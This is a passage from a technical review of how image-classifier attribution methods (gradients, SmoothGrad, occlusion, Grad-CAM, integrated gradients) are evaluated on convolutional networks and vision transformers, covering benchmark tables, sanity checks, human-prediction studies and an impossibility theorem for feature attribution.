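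The outline of the revealed region can itself affect the test result. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if the region is oval and the rest of the canvas is a constant colour, the classifier may predict "balloon". Similarly, a dog-shaped opening in a grey canvas provides the shape of a dog, even if the classifier relied on something else in the full photograph. Starting from a blurred image, as Kapishnikov and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

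A control that keeps the segments but replaces the classifier's scores with random ones would show how much the outlines contribute. *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography* (2022) points out that any method's scores can replace integrated gradients in XRAI, so random numbers would work too. Shuffling the finished averages among segments of similar size would be fairer than giving each pixel a random number, because averages of random numbers lie closer to zero in large segments and the smallest segments would usually rank first. If the shuffled maps still look like objects, that appearance comes from the segmentation. Most of the measured gain also comes from the segmentation if the shuffled maps score nearly as well as the real ones.

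The XRAI paper includes a random map but does not say that the map's scores were combined by segment. *EvalAttAI* (2023) also uses Gaussian noise as its random map. Such noise is scattered over the picture, so a method could beat it as much because its regions are compact as because they are in the right place. The XRAI results also include a more informative comparison, a map of the edges in the picture. On ResNet-50, this map had a higher accuracy score than the gradient map (0.552 against 0.532), although edges contain no information about the classifier.

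The removal test by Hartley and colleagues, described near the beginning, comes close to this control. Its random and gradient rankings used the same superpixels, so the outlines cannot explain why the gradient ranking did better.

Another check replaces the classifier instead of the scores. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed giving the network random weights and comparing the new maps with the old. Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that XRAI depends on the network if integrated gradients does. This is true of how XRAI ranks the segments, but the segments' outlines would not change.

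The shapes in a map can come from the image even when the method doesn't use segments. *GANMEX* (2020) found that maps from integrated gradients and occlusion still showed the shape of a handwritten digit after the network was randomised. One reason is that when the background and the baseline are both black, every background pixel scores zero whatever the network does, so the digit stands out. Passing this randomisation check also proves little. According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023), maps made of random noise easily get high scores on it, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls such checks necessary but not sufficient.

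Some methods take the outlines from something other than the image being explained. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) averages attributions over blocks that are the same for every image. The blocks come from a regular grid, an anatomical atlas or segments drawn from the average edges of the whole test set. A fixed grid cannot trace the object in a particular photograph. *SWAG* builds segments from the saliency map alone, so the boundaries separate areas of high and low importance to the network. This takes only one forward and one backward pass. The outlines depend on the classifier, but they also contain any noise present in the gradient.

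## Ranking the methods on convolutional networks and transformers

Researchers have mostly ranked attribution methods on a few convolutional networks, and a ranking found on ResNet-50 may not hold on a transformer. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a benchmark, released in August, that applied 13 methods to eight trained networks and scored all the maps the same way.

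ResNet-50 was the only purely convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 was the standard vision transformer. The other six networks change how attention works. Swin computes attention only inside small windows. In PVT-v2, each token attends to a shrunken copy of the token grid. MaxViT alternates between local blocks and a sparse grid across the whole image, and MobileViT-v2 mixes attention with convolution. The two sizes of EfficientViT use linear attention, which omits the softmax and needs less computation.

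The simplest of the tests is the Pointing Game. It draws a box around the labelled object and counts a hit if the highest-scoring pixel of the map lies inside. The score is the share of images with a hit:

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Occlusion | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Swin-B | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
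| PVT-v2 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

Occlusion beat the plain gradient on all eight networks, although the gap on MobileViT-v2 was only 0.02. If neither method were better, occlusion would win all eight comparisons once in 256 times. So occlusion ranks above the plain gradient on the transformers, as it does on ResNet-50, at least on this test. SmoothGrad did at least as well as occlusion on seven of the eight networks.

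The full ranking was much less consistent across networks. The correlation between two networks' rankings averaged 0.35 over all pairs, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, it was 0.17. Grad-CAM tied for first on ResNet-50 but came last on EfficientViT-B2.

### A second paper with the same scores

*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, September 2026) reports results for 14 existing methods on ten networks and concludes that none is reliable on every family of transformers. The paper also proposes a competing method, HiLRP, which passes the class score backwards through the network and is designed to keep the total constant from layer to layer.

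The two papers share a first author, and the second does not independently confirm the first. On the eight networks that both cover, the Pointing Game scores are identical for all but two methods. The results on the two additional networks fit the earlier pattern. Occlusion outscored the gradient on both, by 0.92 to 0.73 on the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B and by 0.70 to 0.54 on the transformer DeiT-B.

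The benchmark reports using 1,000 images for these shared scores, while *HiLRP* reports 100 for the same grid of results. The scores suggest that even fewer were used. In the benchmark's columns for PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and EfficientViT-B1, all 33 scores are even hundredths. A sample of 50 images would produce this pattern because each image would be worth 0.02, whereas with 1,000 images about half the scores should end in an odd digit. With 50 images, a score of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.06, so small gaps in the table mean little.

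The benchmark scaled the images' colours with the ImageNet averages for every network, whereas *HiLRP* used each network's own values and warns that the wrong ones can invalidate all the attributions that follow. Identical scores are hard to explain if both descriptions are accurate.

The *HiLRP* table also does not clearly support the claim that only HiLRP is reliable, because the answer depends on whether reliability is judged by the average or the lowest score. HiLRP has the highest average on the transformers, but its scores range from 0.70 to 0.98, while LIME's range from 0.80 to 0.90. HiLRP's lowest score, on ViT-B/16, is also below occlusion's 0.76.

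The papers even explain Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT differently. According to *HiLRP*, linear attention leaves no final grid of features for Grad-CAM to use. In the benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues found a 7 by 7 grid, the same size as in Swin, but the features varied about half as much across it (0.29 against 0.56). They infer that linear attention spreads information so evenly over the grid that Grad-CAM's peak often misses the object. Their sample of twenty images is small, but a direct measurement is better evidence than *HiLRP*'s assumption.

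### What a peak inside a box shows

The Pointing Game is easy to do well on because the objects in these photographs are large and usually near the middle. A randomly chosen pixel lands in the box 61 per cent of the time. The gradient's scores on ViT-B/16, Swin, PVT-v2 and MaxViT are close to that chance level.

A map can concentrate on the object even when its brightest pixel lies outside it, so Nishankar and colleagues also measured the share of the total attribution that falls within the object's exact outline. A uniform map would score 0.18. The gradient scored 0.28 on MaxViT, although its brightest pixel landed on the object slightly less often than chance. Grad-CAM had perfect Pointing Game scores on Swin, MaxViT and MobileViT-v2, but the share of its attribution on the object was only 0.51 to 0.60. On ResNet-50, SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies raised the Pointing Game score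 from 0.82 to 0.97 but the share on the object only from 0.44 to 0.46, so most of the gain on that network came from removing stray bright pixels. The experiment did not include occlusion.

Like other comparisons with an object's outline, neither score measures faithfulness, and even a map that always marks the centre of the picture usually hits the box. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar and colleagues tested such a map, a fixed blob that ignores the image and the network. It beat every real method on two common measures of overlap with the object. They also found that an existing method's attributions added up to zero on four transformers, when they should have added up to the class score. The method's Pointing Game scores on those networks were still between 0.80 and 0.93, because a map that sums to zero can still have its peak on the object.

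### Grids of four photographs

Instead of using bounding boxes, the methods can be tested on a picture assembled from four photographs of different classes. A good map for "husky" should lie in the quarter that contains the husky photograph. That quarter includes the background, so the method isn't penalized if the classifier relies on the snow behind the husky.

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) tested attribution methods on two-by-two grids of ImageNet photographs that the network had classified with at least 99 per cent confidence. They scored each map by the share of its positive attribution that fell in the correct quarter, so a uniform map would score 0.25. Pixel-level gradient-based maps did poorly on both VGG11 and ResNet18, with positive attribution almost as likely to fall outside the correct quarter as inside it.

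But the other quarters can contain evidence for the class too. In one grid, two of the four photographs showed dogs of different breeds, and the occlusion map for the first dog's breed highlighted both dogs. The network processes the whole grid, so fur in the second photograph may have raised the first breed's score, in which case the test would penalize a correct map.

Rao and colleagues therefore built a version in which they knew that some pixels could not matter. They passed each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gave each its own final classifier, so changing one photograph could not affect another's score. Gradients were therefore zero outside the correct quarter. Occlusion also did well, since covering a disconnected photograph doesn't change the score. This version doesn't show which of the two methods better identifies the important pixels within a photograph.

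The test does expose flaws in other methods. Rao and colleagues put a second photograph of the same class in the opposite corner. Grad-CAM highlighted both, although only one was connected to the score, because it averages gradients over all positions, which discards their locations. RISE, whose random masks never give irrelevant pixels a score of exactly zero, also assigned importance to disconnected photographs.

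### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM starts from the last convolutional layer, so it explains only the final part of the network, while a pixel-level gradient passes through all of it. To find out how much of Grad-CAM's advantage comes from this easier task, Rao and colleagues applied each method to the input, a middle layer and the last layer with spatial positions.

At the last layer, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input located the correct quarter about as well as Grad-CAM did. The 2026 benchmark compares the methods as people normally use them, with Grad-CAM computed at a late layer and the gradients at the pixels, so part of Grad-CAM's lead over the gradient probably comes from the difference in layer.

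Rao and colleagues also closed the gap for maps computed at the input pixels by blurring the finished maps. On VGG11, integrated gradients blurred over a window 257 pixels wide did better on the connected grid than Grad-CAM at the last layer. The correlation between the two methods' scores also rose from 0.34 to 0.80, so they tended to succeed and fail on the same pictures. However, the blurring window was wider than each photograph in the grid, which was 224 pixels wide. The test checks only whether a map highlights the right quarter of the grid, so it does not penalise the loss of smaller details, such as the difference between an eye and an ear.

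Blurring works only if the positive and negative scores are meaningful on average. It helped the gradient multiplied by the input on VGG11 but not on ResNet18, so which method works can differ even between two convolutional networks. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, which re-centres the values inside ResNet18 around zero and so makes their signs less informative. They tested a VGG11 with batch normalisation added, and blurring did not help there either.

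### Tests that remove pixels

Deletion and insertion tests need no boxes or grids, and they measure how the network responds rather than where the object is. But they remove pixels, as occlusion does, so they can repeat its errors. If a black square lowers the class score merely because it stands out, a deletion test that also fills with black counts the same drop in favour of the occlusion map. A gradient map that assigns the area little importance gets a worse result, even though it may be right.

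The Faithfulness Estimate in the 2026 benchmark removes 448 input features at a time and measures how well the attributions agree with the changes in the output. Although this test removes pixels, as occlusion does, the gradient beat occlusion on five of the eight networks, most clearly on PVT-v2 (0.228 against 0.008) and Swin (0.159 against −0.045). Occlusion was ahead on ResNet-50 (0.160 against 0.138), ViT-B/16 (0.079 against −0.050) and EfficientViT-B1 (0.234 against 0.114).

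The shared operation evidently did not guarantee that occlusion would win. One possible reason is that the benchmark dropped the signs of all scores before testing, so a region whose covering raises the class score can look as important as one whose covering lowers it. The differences across all methods on this test also just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.055), and Nishankar and colleagues treat them as inconclusive.

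Another test in both papers, Faithfulness Correlation, did not distinguish between the methods. It removes 20 random sets of 224 input features from an image and correlates the change in the output with the sum of the attributions in each set. The average correlations for all methods and networks were between −0.072 and 0.085, while the values for single images had a standard deviation of about 0.23.

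*HiLRP* explains this by the robustness of modern networks, whose output hardly changes when part of the image is missing. But a correlation doesn't depend on how large the changes are, only on whether they follow the attributions. A simpler explanation for the spread is the number of sets. If two quantities are unrelated, the correlation computed from n pairs has a standard deviation of

1/√(n − 1),

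which is 0.23 for n = 20. Each image's value was therefore about as variable as pure chance would make it. The software's default is 100 sets, which would reduce this to 0.10, and Nishankar and colleagues cut the number to save computation. With a similar measure but different settings, Muzellec and colleagues had obtained values around 0.4 for both the gradient and occlusion on ResNet50. The null result therefore shows that this configuration is useless for ranking methods, but not that faithfulness is impossible to measure on transformers.

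### Which class the map explains

In their breast-MRI study, Poolpol and colleagues identify another problem with removal tests, besides the missingness bias that their choice of fillings revealed. Some attention-based methods produce the same map for every class, while Grad-CAM produces separate maps for "malignant" and "benign". A test that tracks confidence in "malignant" therefore favors methods that can single out the evidence for that class over methods that mark everything the network attends to.

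To measure the advantage, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each class-specific method's maps over the three classes and repeated the deletion test, blocking the removed squares in the attention layers:

| Method (lower is better) | Map for one class | Average over classes |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Attention Rollout | no such map | 0.413 |
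| Random order | 0.512 | 0.512 |

Attention Rollout combines the attention weights of all layers, and Gradient Attention Rollout adds gradients for a chosen class. When class information was removed, adding gradients gave almost no improvement, and Grad-CAM performed worse than both rollout methods. The averaged maps used for this comparison also took the absolute size of the gradients, so the loss of class information may not explain the whole change. Still, a ranking that mixes class-specific methods with methods that ignore class partly reflects this difference in what they explain.

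Methods with similar scores can also highlight noticeably different areas, as Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout did for scans without a lesion. The study did not test occlusion or plain gradients, which are both class-specific.

### Giving the network random weights

All these tests measure how good a map is, whereas an older check examines whether the map depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of Inception v3 with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output and working back to the input. After each step, they compared the new map with the original.

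Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but also discards negative slopes at every ReLU, failed the check most clearly. Its sharp, attractive outlines of the object hardly changed even when every weight was random. An edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp transitions in a picture, produced very similar images without any network. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed.

A calculation in the paper shows how edges can appear in a map without any learning. In a network with a single convolutional layer, a pixel's gradient depends only on which ReLUs are active in its 3 by 3 neighbourhood. In a uniform area, every neighbourhood has the same pattern of active units, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows up in the map whatever the weights are.

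In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Networks trained this way learn nothing general about the classes. The gradient map changed substantially, while integrated gradients still showed the outline of the input. However, the signs of the integrated-gradients scores did change, which is not visible in a map that shows only the size of the scores. In the first check, too, the correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

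Later work limits what the check can say about the ranking of methods. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps partly with a standard measure of image similarity, which for two corresponding areas A and B contains the factor

(2 · covariance of A and B + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C),

where C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and C is 0.01. Two maps with a covariance of 0.5 get 0.50, and two unrelated maps get 0.005. Since low similarity counts as success, this factor explains why random noise does so well on the check, as *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* points out. The gradient may owe some of its good result to its speckle.

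The same paper argues that a faithful map should not change completely when the later layers are randomised. If the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, random weights in the later layers cannot make the network respond to it, so the lake should stay dark in the map. In a ResNet-34, the class scores themselves remained correlated with the original scores after the experimenters randomised a layer, because ResNets also carry each block's input around the block.

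In the paper's test that replaced image regions with a blurred copy, the order reversed, and guided backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient. The two results are compatible because an outline that hardly depends on the weights can still coincide with the object, and covering the object changes the prediction.

The outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that each contained a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label, and both guided backpropagation and the gradient passed. So failing on ordinary photographs does not prove that a method always ignores the network, but it does mean that a sharp map of a photograph is no evidence of what the network has learned.

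### Rankings that survive a change of test

The benchmark can be used to count how often occlusion and the plain gradient keep the same order, and how often SmoothGrad and the plain gradient do. It also includes Max-Sensitivity, which measures how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. The measure favours smooth maps and would give a perfect score to a map that never changes.

| Test on eight networks | Occlusion beats the gradient | SmoothGrad beats the gradient |
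|---|---|---|
| Peak inside the object's box | 8 | 8 |
| Share of attribution on the object | not measured | 6, with one tie |
| Stability under small changes | 4 | 8 |
| Agreement with the output as pixels are removed | 3 | 2 |

Occlusion beats the gradient at locating objects on both convolutional networks and transformers, but not at predicting the network's output. SmoothGrad beats the gradient more consistently, though not in the last row. Muzellec and colleagues had found both SmoothGrad and occlusion slightly ahead of the gradient on insertion and deletion with ResNet50, so even tests that remove pixels can produce different rankings of the three methods.

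Grad-CAM's failure on linear attention is more consistent. On EfficientViT-B2, its peak fell inside the box less often than a random pixel would, it put about the same share of attribution on the object as a uniform map would, and its map was unstable. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar and colleagues also compared the methods with estimated Shapley values for image segments. Grad-CAM's correlation with these values was 0.515 on a small Swin network and 0.077 on EfficientViT-B2, where the plain gradient reached 0.240.

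The order of the costs is clear as well. Occlusion took 11 seconds per image on average, and the plain gradient took 0.03.

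## What people learn about a classifier from the maps

Automatic tests measure how well a map matches a classifier, but not whether people learn anything from the map. To test this, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, had people study maps of a classifier's answers and then predict its answers on new pictures. Someone who understands the rule a classifier follows should be able to predict its answers, including the wrong ones.

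### Predicting a classifier's answers

In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures, each shown with the classifier's answer and a map, and then predicted the classifier's answer for seven new pictures without maps. Colin and colleagues hid the maps during the test because a map can reveal the answer. If a method coloured its maps red for one class and blue for the other, participants could predict every answer from the colour without learning anything about the classifier. Participants could look back at the five studied pictures during the test, so it did not depend on memory.

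One of the two comparison groups saw no maps. The other saw maps of the areas that tend to catch the human eye, which do not depend on the classifier. This group shows whether any heatmap helps, perhaps by making people look more closely. Each person was in only one group, so nobody could carry over what they learned from another method. The researchers gathered data from 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They analysed the answers of the 723 who passed a practice session, a quiz on the instructions and attention checks, which left about 30 per group.

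The three tasks represented three uses of an explanation. In the first, a network told huskies from wolves by the background, snow or grass, and participants had to notice this bias. In the second, a network sorted leaves into two plant families that lay people cannot tell apart by leaf outline. The network appeared to use fine details, such as the veins or the leaf edge. In the third, a ResNet50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to understand its errors. For the huskies and the foxes, the network was wrong on half of the pictures shown, so someone who always named the right animal would score only 50 per cent.

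The score is the average accuracy of a group divided by that of the group without maps. On the huskies, for example, the occlusion group was right 74.9 per cent of the time and the group without maps 61.6 per cent, which gives 1.22. An asterisk marks the groups that did significantly better than the group without maps:

| What participants saw | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
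| Maps unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient saliency maps | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |

Region maps clearly helped more than the plain gradient on the huskies. But SmoothGrad, which scores single pixels, did about as well there as occlusion, so a pixel map can work once averaging has removed most of the speckle. On the leaves, the plain gradient scored slightly higher than both region methods, but the gap was only 0.03. Chance alone typically shifts a score based on 630 answers (30 people answering 21 questions each) by 0.02 or 0.03.

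Colin and colleagues suggest that the best method depends on the size of the cue. A gradient map breaks a stretch of snow into many separate dots, so the reader cannot tell whether the network uses the snow or a collection of small details. The grey square used in occlusion is too coarse to pick out the veins of a leaf. The scores from individual rounds fit this account, though people also learned from the less suitable map, only more slowly. On the leaves, the gradient group was right 83.2 per cent of the time after five pictures and the occlusion group 78.8 per cent, but by the third round the two were nearly level at 82.4 and 82.9. On the huskies, the gradient group started near chance at 53.9 per cent and reached 73.3, compared with 62.9 for the group without maps.

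No map helped with the foxes, which agrees with an earlier study of ImageNet that Colin and colleagues cite. They looked for a reason first in faithfulness, as measured by the deletion test, but it did not predict usefulness. Some of the least useful methods on the other two tasks were among the best on that test. They also estimated each map's complexity from the size of its compressed image file. Simpler maps were more useful on the huskies, but complexity could not explain why the maps failed on the foxes. Finally, they looked at how similar the highlighted parts of the two classes were. On the foxes, every method highlighted parts that look much alike in both species, and across the tasks usefulness fell as this similarity rose.

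They conclude from this that a map shows where to look but not what to look for. This is plausible, but the three tasks they compare also differ in other ways. The network may follow no simple rule for the foxes, or the rule may take more than 15 pictures to learn. In either case, a better kind of explanation might not have helped much.

### What a location leaves out

Suppose a network separates two species of fox by their ears. It might use the ear's length, rim colour or fur texture, or it might use the ear only in combination with the muzzle. All four rules can produce a map in which the ear is bright, but they classify a fox with long, pale ears differently.

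Occlusion cannot distinguish between these rules, because a grey square removes length, colour and texture together. The signed gradient gives somewhat more information, such as whether a little more red at the rim would raise the score, but the usual saliency map omits this. Even the full list of 150,528 rates does not name a property such as length. Neither map shows whether the network needs both ears or only one. Each map also describes only one picture, so the reader has to use several to work out what the network will do with the next.

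*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) presents two maps for the same photograph of a husky. One shows the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", but they look essentially the same. Researchers usually publish maps only for the correct class, which hides this similarity. A reader who sees only the husky map, centred on the dog, will think it explains the answer. Rudin warns that such maps could look identical for all classes even if the network were always wrong.

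The example uses attention maps of a single picture, and Rudin does not measure how often the problem occurs. But it can also arise with gradients and with occlusion. Suppose a picture has two input dimensions, and the gradient is (3, −2) for the husky score and (−3, 2) for the flute score. Any small change that raises one score lowers the other by the same amount, but if the maps show only absolute values, both show 3 and 2. For occlusion, suppose that covering the dog's face lowers the probability of "husky" from 0.90 to 0.45 and that of "flute" from 0.0002 to 0.0001, while covering the grass changes neither. The first drop is 4,500 times as large as the second, but the two maps look identical if the software scales each to its own brightest point.

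In both cases the network responds differently to the two classes, but the way the map is drawn hides the difference. Keeping the signs would solve the first case, and printing the scale would solve the second. A map of the difference between two class scores would also show why the network chose one class over the other, which is the more natural question. Zeiler and Fergus's label map did something similar when it showed "tennis ball" as the class competing with "Pomeranian".

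*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) tested whether people could tell maps for different objects apart. 200 participants saw maps for photographs that contained at least two objects and had to work out which object each map was for. If a method produced the same map for both objects, they could only guess. This is a better test than asking whether a map looks convincing, because a map that outlines everything in the picture would fail it. However, both objects were in the photograph, so the test does not cover Rudin's case, where the flute is absent.

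### Cues that nobody suspects

People who use maps to find faults in a classifier often do not know what fault to look for. *Why Should I Trust You?* describes the experiment that made the husky example famous. Graduate students first saw ten of the classifier's answers, including a husky on snow that it called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it called a husky. They then saw LIME explanations, which highlighted the snow and helped them notice the bias. The sample was small, and all the students had taken a machine learning course. Snow is also easy to see and name, and the two misclassified pictures reveal the classifier's reliance on it.

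*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) made the task harder. In its example, an engineer receives a network that grades arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that the network relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

They trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. In the training images of one class they planted a cue, which was a text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a network had come to rely on the cue, they added it to images that lacked it. They counted the network as relying on the cue if more than 85 per cent of these images moved into the marked class, and as sound if fewer than 10 per cent did for every cue and class. They then compared gradient maps from both kinds of network with a standard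 measure of image similarity, where 1 means identical and two images of random noise score close to 0. These are the results for the plain gradient and the text tag:

| Maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relying network on a tagged image, and an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Sound network on a tagged image, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
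| Both networks on the same untagged image | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The gradient marks the tag when a network relies on it (first row), but it marks the tag almost as strongly when the network ignores it, and even more strongly on the dogs (second row). A bright tag is therefore poor evidence that the network uses it. SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation had the same weakness.

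The gradient can be expected to produce this kind of false alarm. A network can be sensitive to slight changes in the sharp edges of a tag even when the tag does not determine the class, just as Kim and colleagues' network was sensitive to a corner filled with random pixels. Occlusion should do better, because if adding the tag changes few of a network's classifications, covering it should also change few, unless the grey square itself affects them. Adebayo and colleagues did not test occlusion, so this remains a prediction.

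The third row simulates an engineer who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no sign of the problem. Their rule of thumb counts values between 0.2 and 0.4 as weak similarity, so the two networks' maps differed considerably. But Woerl and colleagues found that maps also differ considerably between equally sound networks, using thirty networks that differed only by chance. The useful comparison would therefore be between two sound networks. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may reveal unknown cues, and proposes measuring this by comparing explanations from networks with and without the cue. Such a measure can show that the maps contain information about the cue, but not that a person would notice it, and the engineer in the example has only one network.

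None of the four gradient methods revealed the classifier's reliance on blur, even when the researchers knew what to look for. Blur has no single location, and a map that marks the background gives the reader no reason to suspect it, because most photographs have a background and many are slightly out of focus there. Occlusion should also have difficulty detecting blur, for the same reason that covering a small square can miss a classifier's reliance on grass.

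Two hundred people then took part in a study of the dog classifier, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely". One group knew that the network might rely on a planted cue, and the other had no warning. The median ratings were:

| Help that participants received | Sound network, no warning | Relying network, no warning | Relying network, with warning |
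|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty network. SmoothGrad maps helped somewhat, since people who saw them rated the faulty network one point below the sound one, while people without any explanation rated both the same. But even people who had been warned rated the faulty network no lower than 3, the middle of the scale, when they saw SmoothGrad maps.

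Only TCAV led the warned participants to reject the network. It tests a concept that the user chooses, such as hospital tags. The user collects images that show the concept and trains a linear classifier to separate the network's internal responses to them from its responses to other images. This gives a direction inside the network that stands for "more tag", and TCAV computes how fast a class score changes in that direction. TCAV produced fewer false alarms than the gradient methods, but it did not detect the blur, and it can only find a cue that someone has thought of testing. The scores for other concepts, such as the wrist or the finger joints in the hand X-rays, did not reveal that the network was relying on a tag.

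### An impossibility theorem

Integrated gradients has a further limit, which would remain even if people read its maps perfectly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who wants to know how a network's output responds when one input changes by up to a certain amount and the others stay fixed. The question might be whether the output rises or falls, or whether it changes at all. The user must choose between two possible behaviours using only the attribution.

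The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The attribution is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the network's output is a sum of separate functions of each input, the score of an input depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value satisfy both conditions.
2. The baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about. A black baseline usually does if the question concerns a slight change in brightness.
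3. The network could be any member of a rich set of functions. Whatever the output does within the range, the set must contain functions that do exactly that and consist of straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

Under these assumptions, every rule for choosing between the two behaviours satisfies

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

where sensitivity and specificity are the guaranteed chances of choosing correctly when the first or the second behaviour is the true one. A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 without looking at the attribution.

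Functions of a single input show why. Let the input be 4 and the baseline 0, and suppose the user asks about the range from 3 to 5. With only one input, completeness forces the score to be the output at 4 minus the output at 0. The functions below run in straight lines between the values given:

| Output at 0 | Output at 3 | Output at 4 | Output at 5 | Score | Behaviour between 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
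| 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | rises |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | stays flat |
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | falls |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 | rises |

The first three functions have the same score but each behaves differently. The first and the last behave identically in the range but have different scores. A positive score therefore does not mean that raising the input raises the output, and a score of zero does not mean that the input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such functions exist for any input, any local behaviour and any score, and extend the result to groups of inputs.

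The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete. Its values at 4 are 0.5, 0, −1 and 0.5, which match the four behaviours. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always gives the correct answer if the changes are small enough. For larger changes it can be wrong, as it is under saturation.

The theorem does not cover occlusion either, because occlusion scores need not add up to the total when inputs interact. But for functions of one input, an occlusion score with the same baseline is the same difference, so the first three functions also get identical occlusion scores. Each score is exactly the effect of moving the input from 4 to 0, but predictions based on it about the effect of a different change can be wrong.

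The theorem concerns guarantees, so integrated gradients could still work on some networks. Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. For the simple functions a·x^n − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution, they prove that under mild conditions on the baseline the sign of the attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time. They also trained convolutional networks on three sets of small images and changed single pixels by up to 10 per cent of their range. Attributions were close to random guessing at predicting whether the output would rise or fall and whether the pixel mattered more than most others. All five methods they tried did this poorly on images, including the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which had sometimes done much better on tabular data. But few people want to know the effect of a small change to one pixel, so this experiment has little bearing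 on whether a map can help someone notice that a classifier relies on snow.

Testing the change directly avoids the theorem, because the user no longer depends on a single number. Running the network at 3, 4 and 5 separates the first three functions at once. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how many runs such a test needs. Suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as the input, the range has width δ, and the user wants to detect an effect of size ε. With n random values from the range, the chance of detecting it is

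1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))^n.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each run has a 0.4 chance of finding the effect, and five runs find it with a probability of 0.92. The number of runs needed rises steeply when many inputs vary together. For ten pixels the chance per run is about 0.4^10, or 0.0001, which fits the roughly 20,000 runs they give for a detection rate above 90 per cent. A blind search needs that many runs, but someone who wants to know what happens when a particular tag disappears from a particular X-ray needs only one more.

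A later paper, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are correlated. "Complete" evidently means here that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that scores add up. The earlier example of two pixels that always have the same value shows why. If one network relies only on the first pixel and another only on the second, a ranking that stays the same for both networks is wrong about one of them, unless it leaves the two pixels unordered.

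### Testing a guess with an edit

One can accept all of these results and still defend the maps as a source of hypotheses. The map suggests that the network uses the snow, and a controlled edit, such as replacing the snow with grass, tests whether it does. Fong and Vedaldi worked this way with the spoon in the "chocolate sauce" picture.

Adebayo and colleagues' experiment supports this defence well, perhaps unintentionally. They knew which networks relied on a cue because they had added the cue to clean images and counted how many answers changed. This method detected reliance on the blur as well as on the tag, although no gradient map revealed the blur reliably. Edits can also separate features that share a location. Recolouring a fox's ear without changing its shape tests colour alone, and lengthening it tests length.

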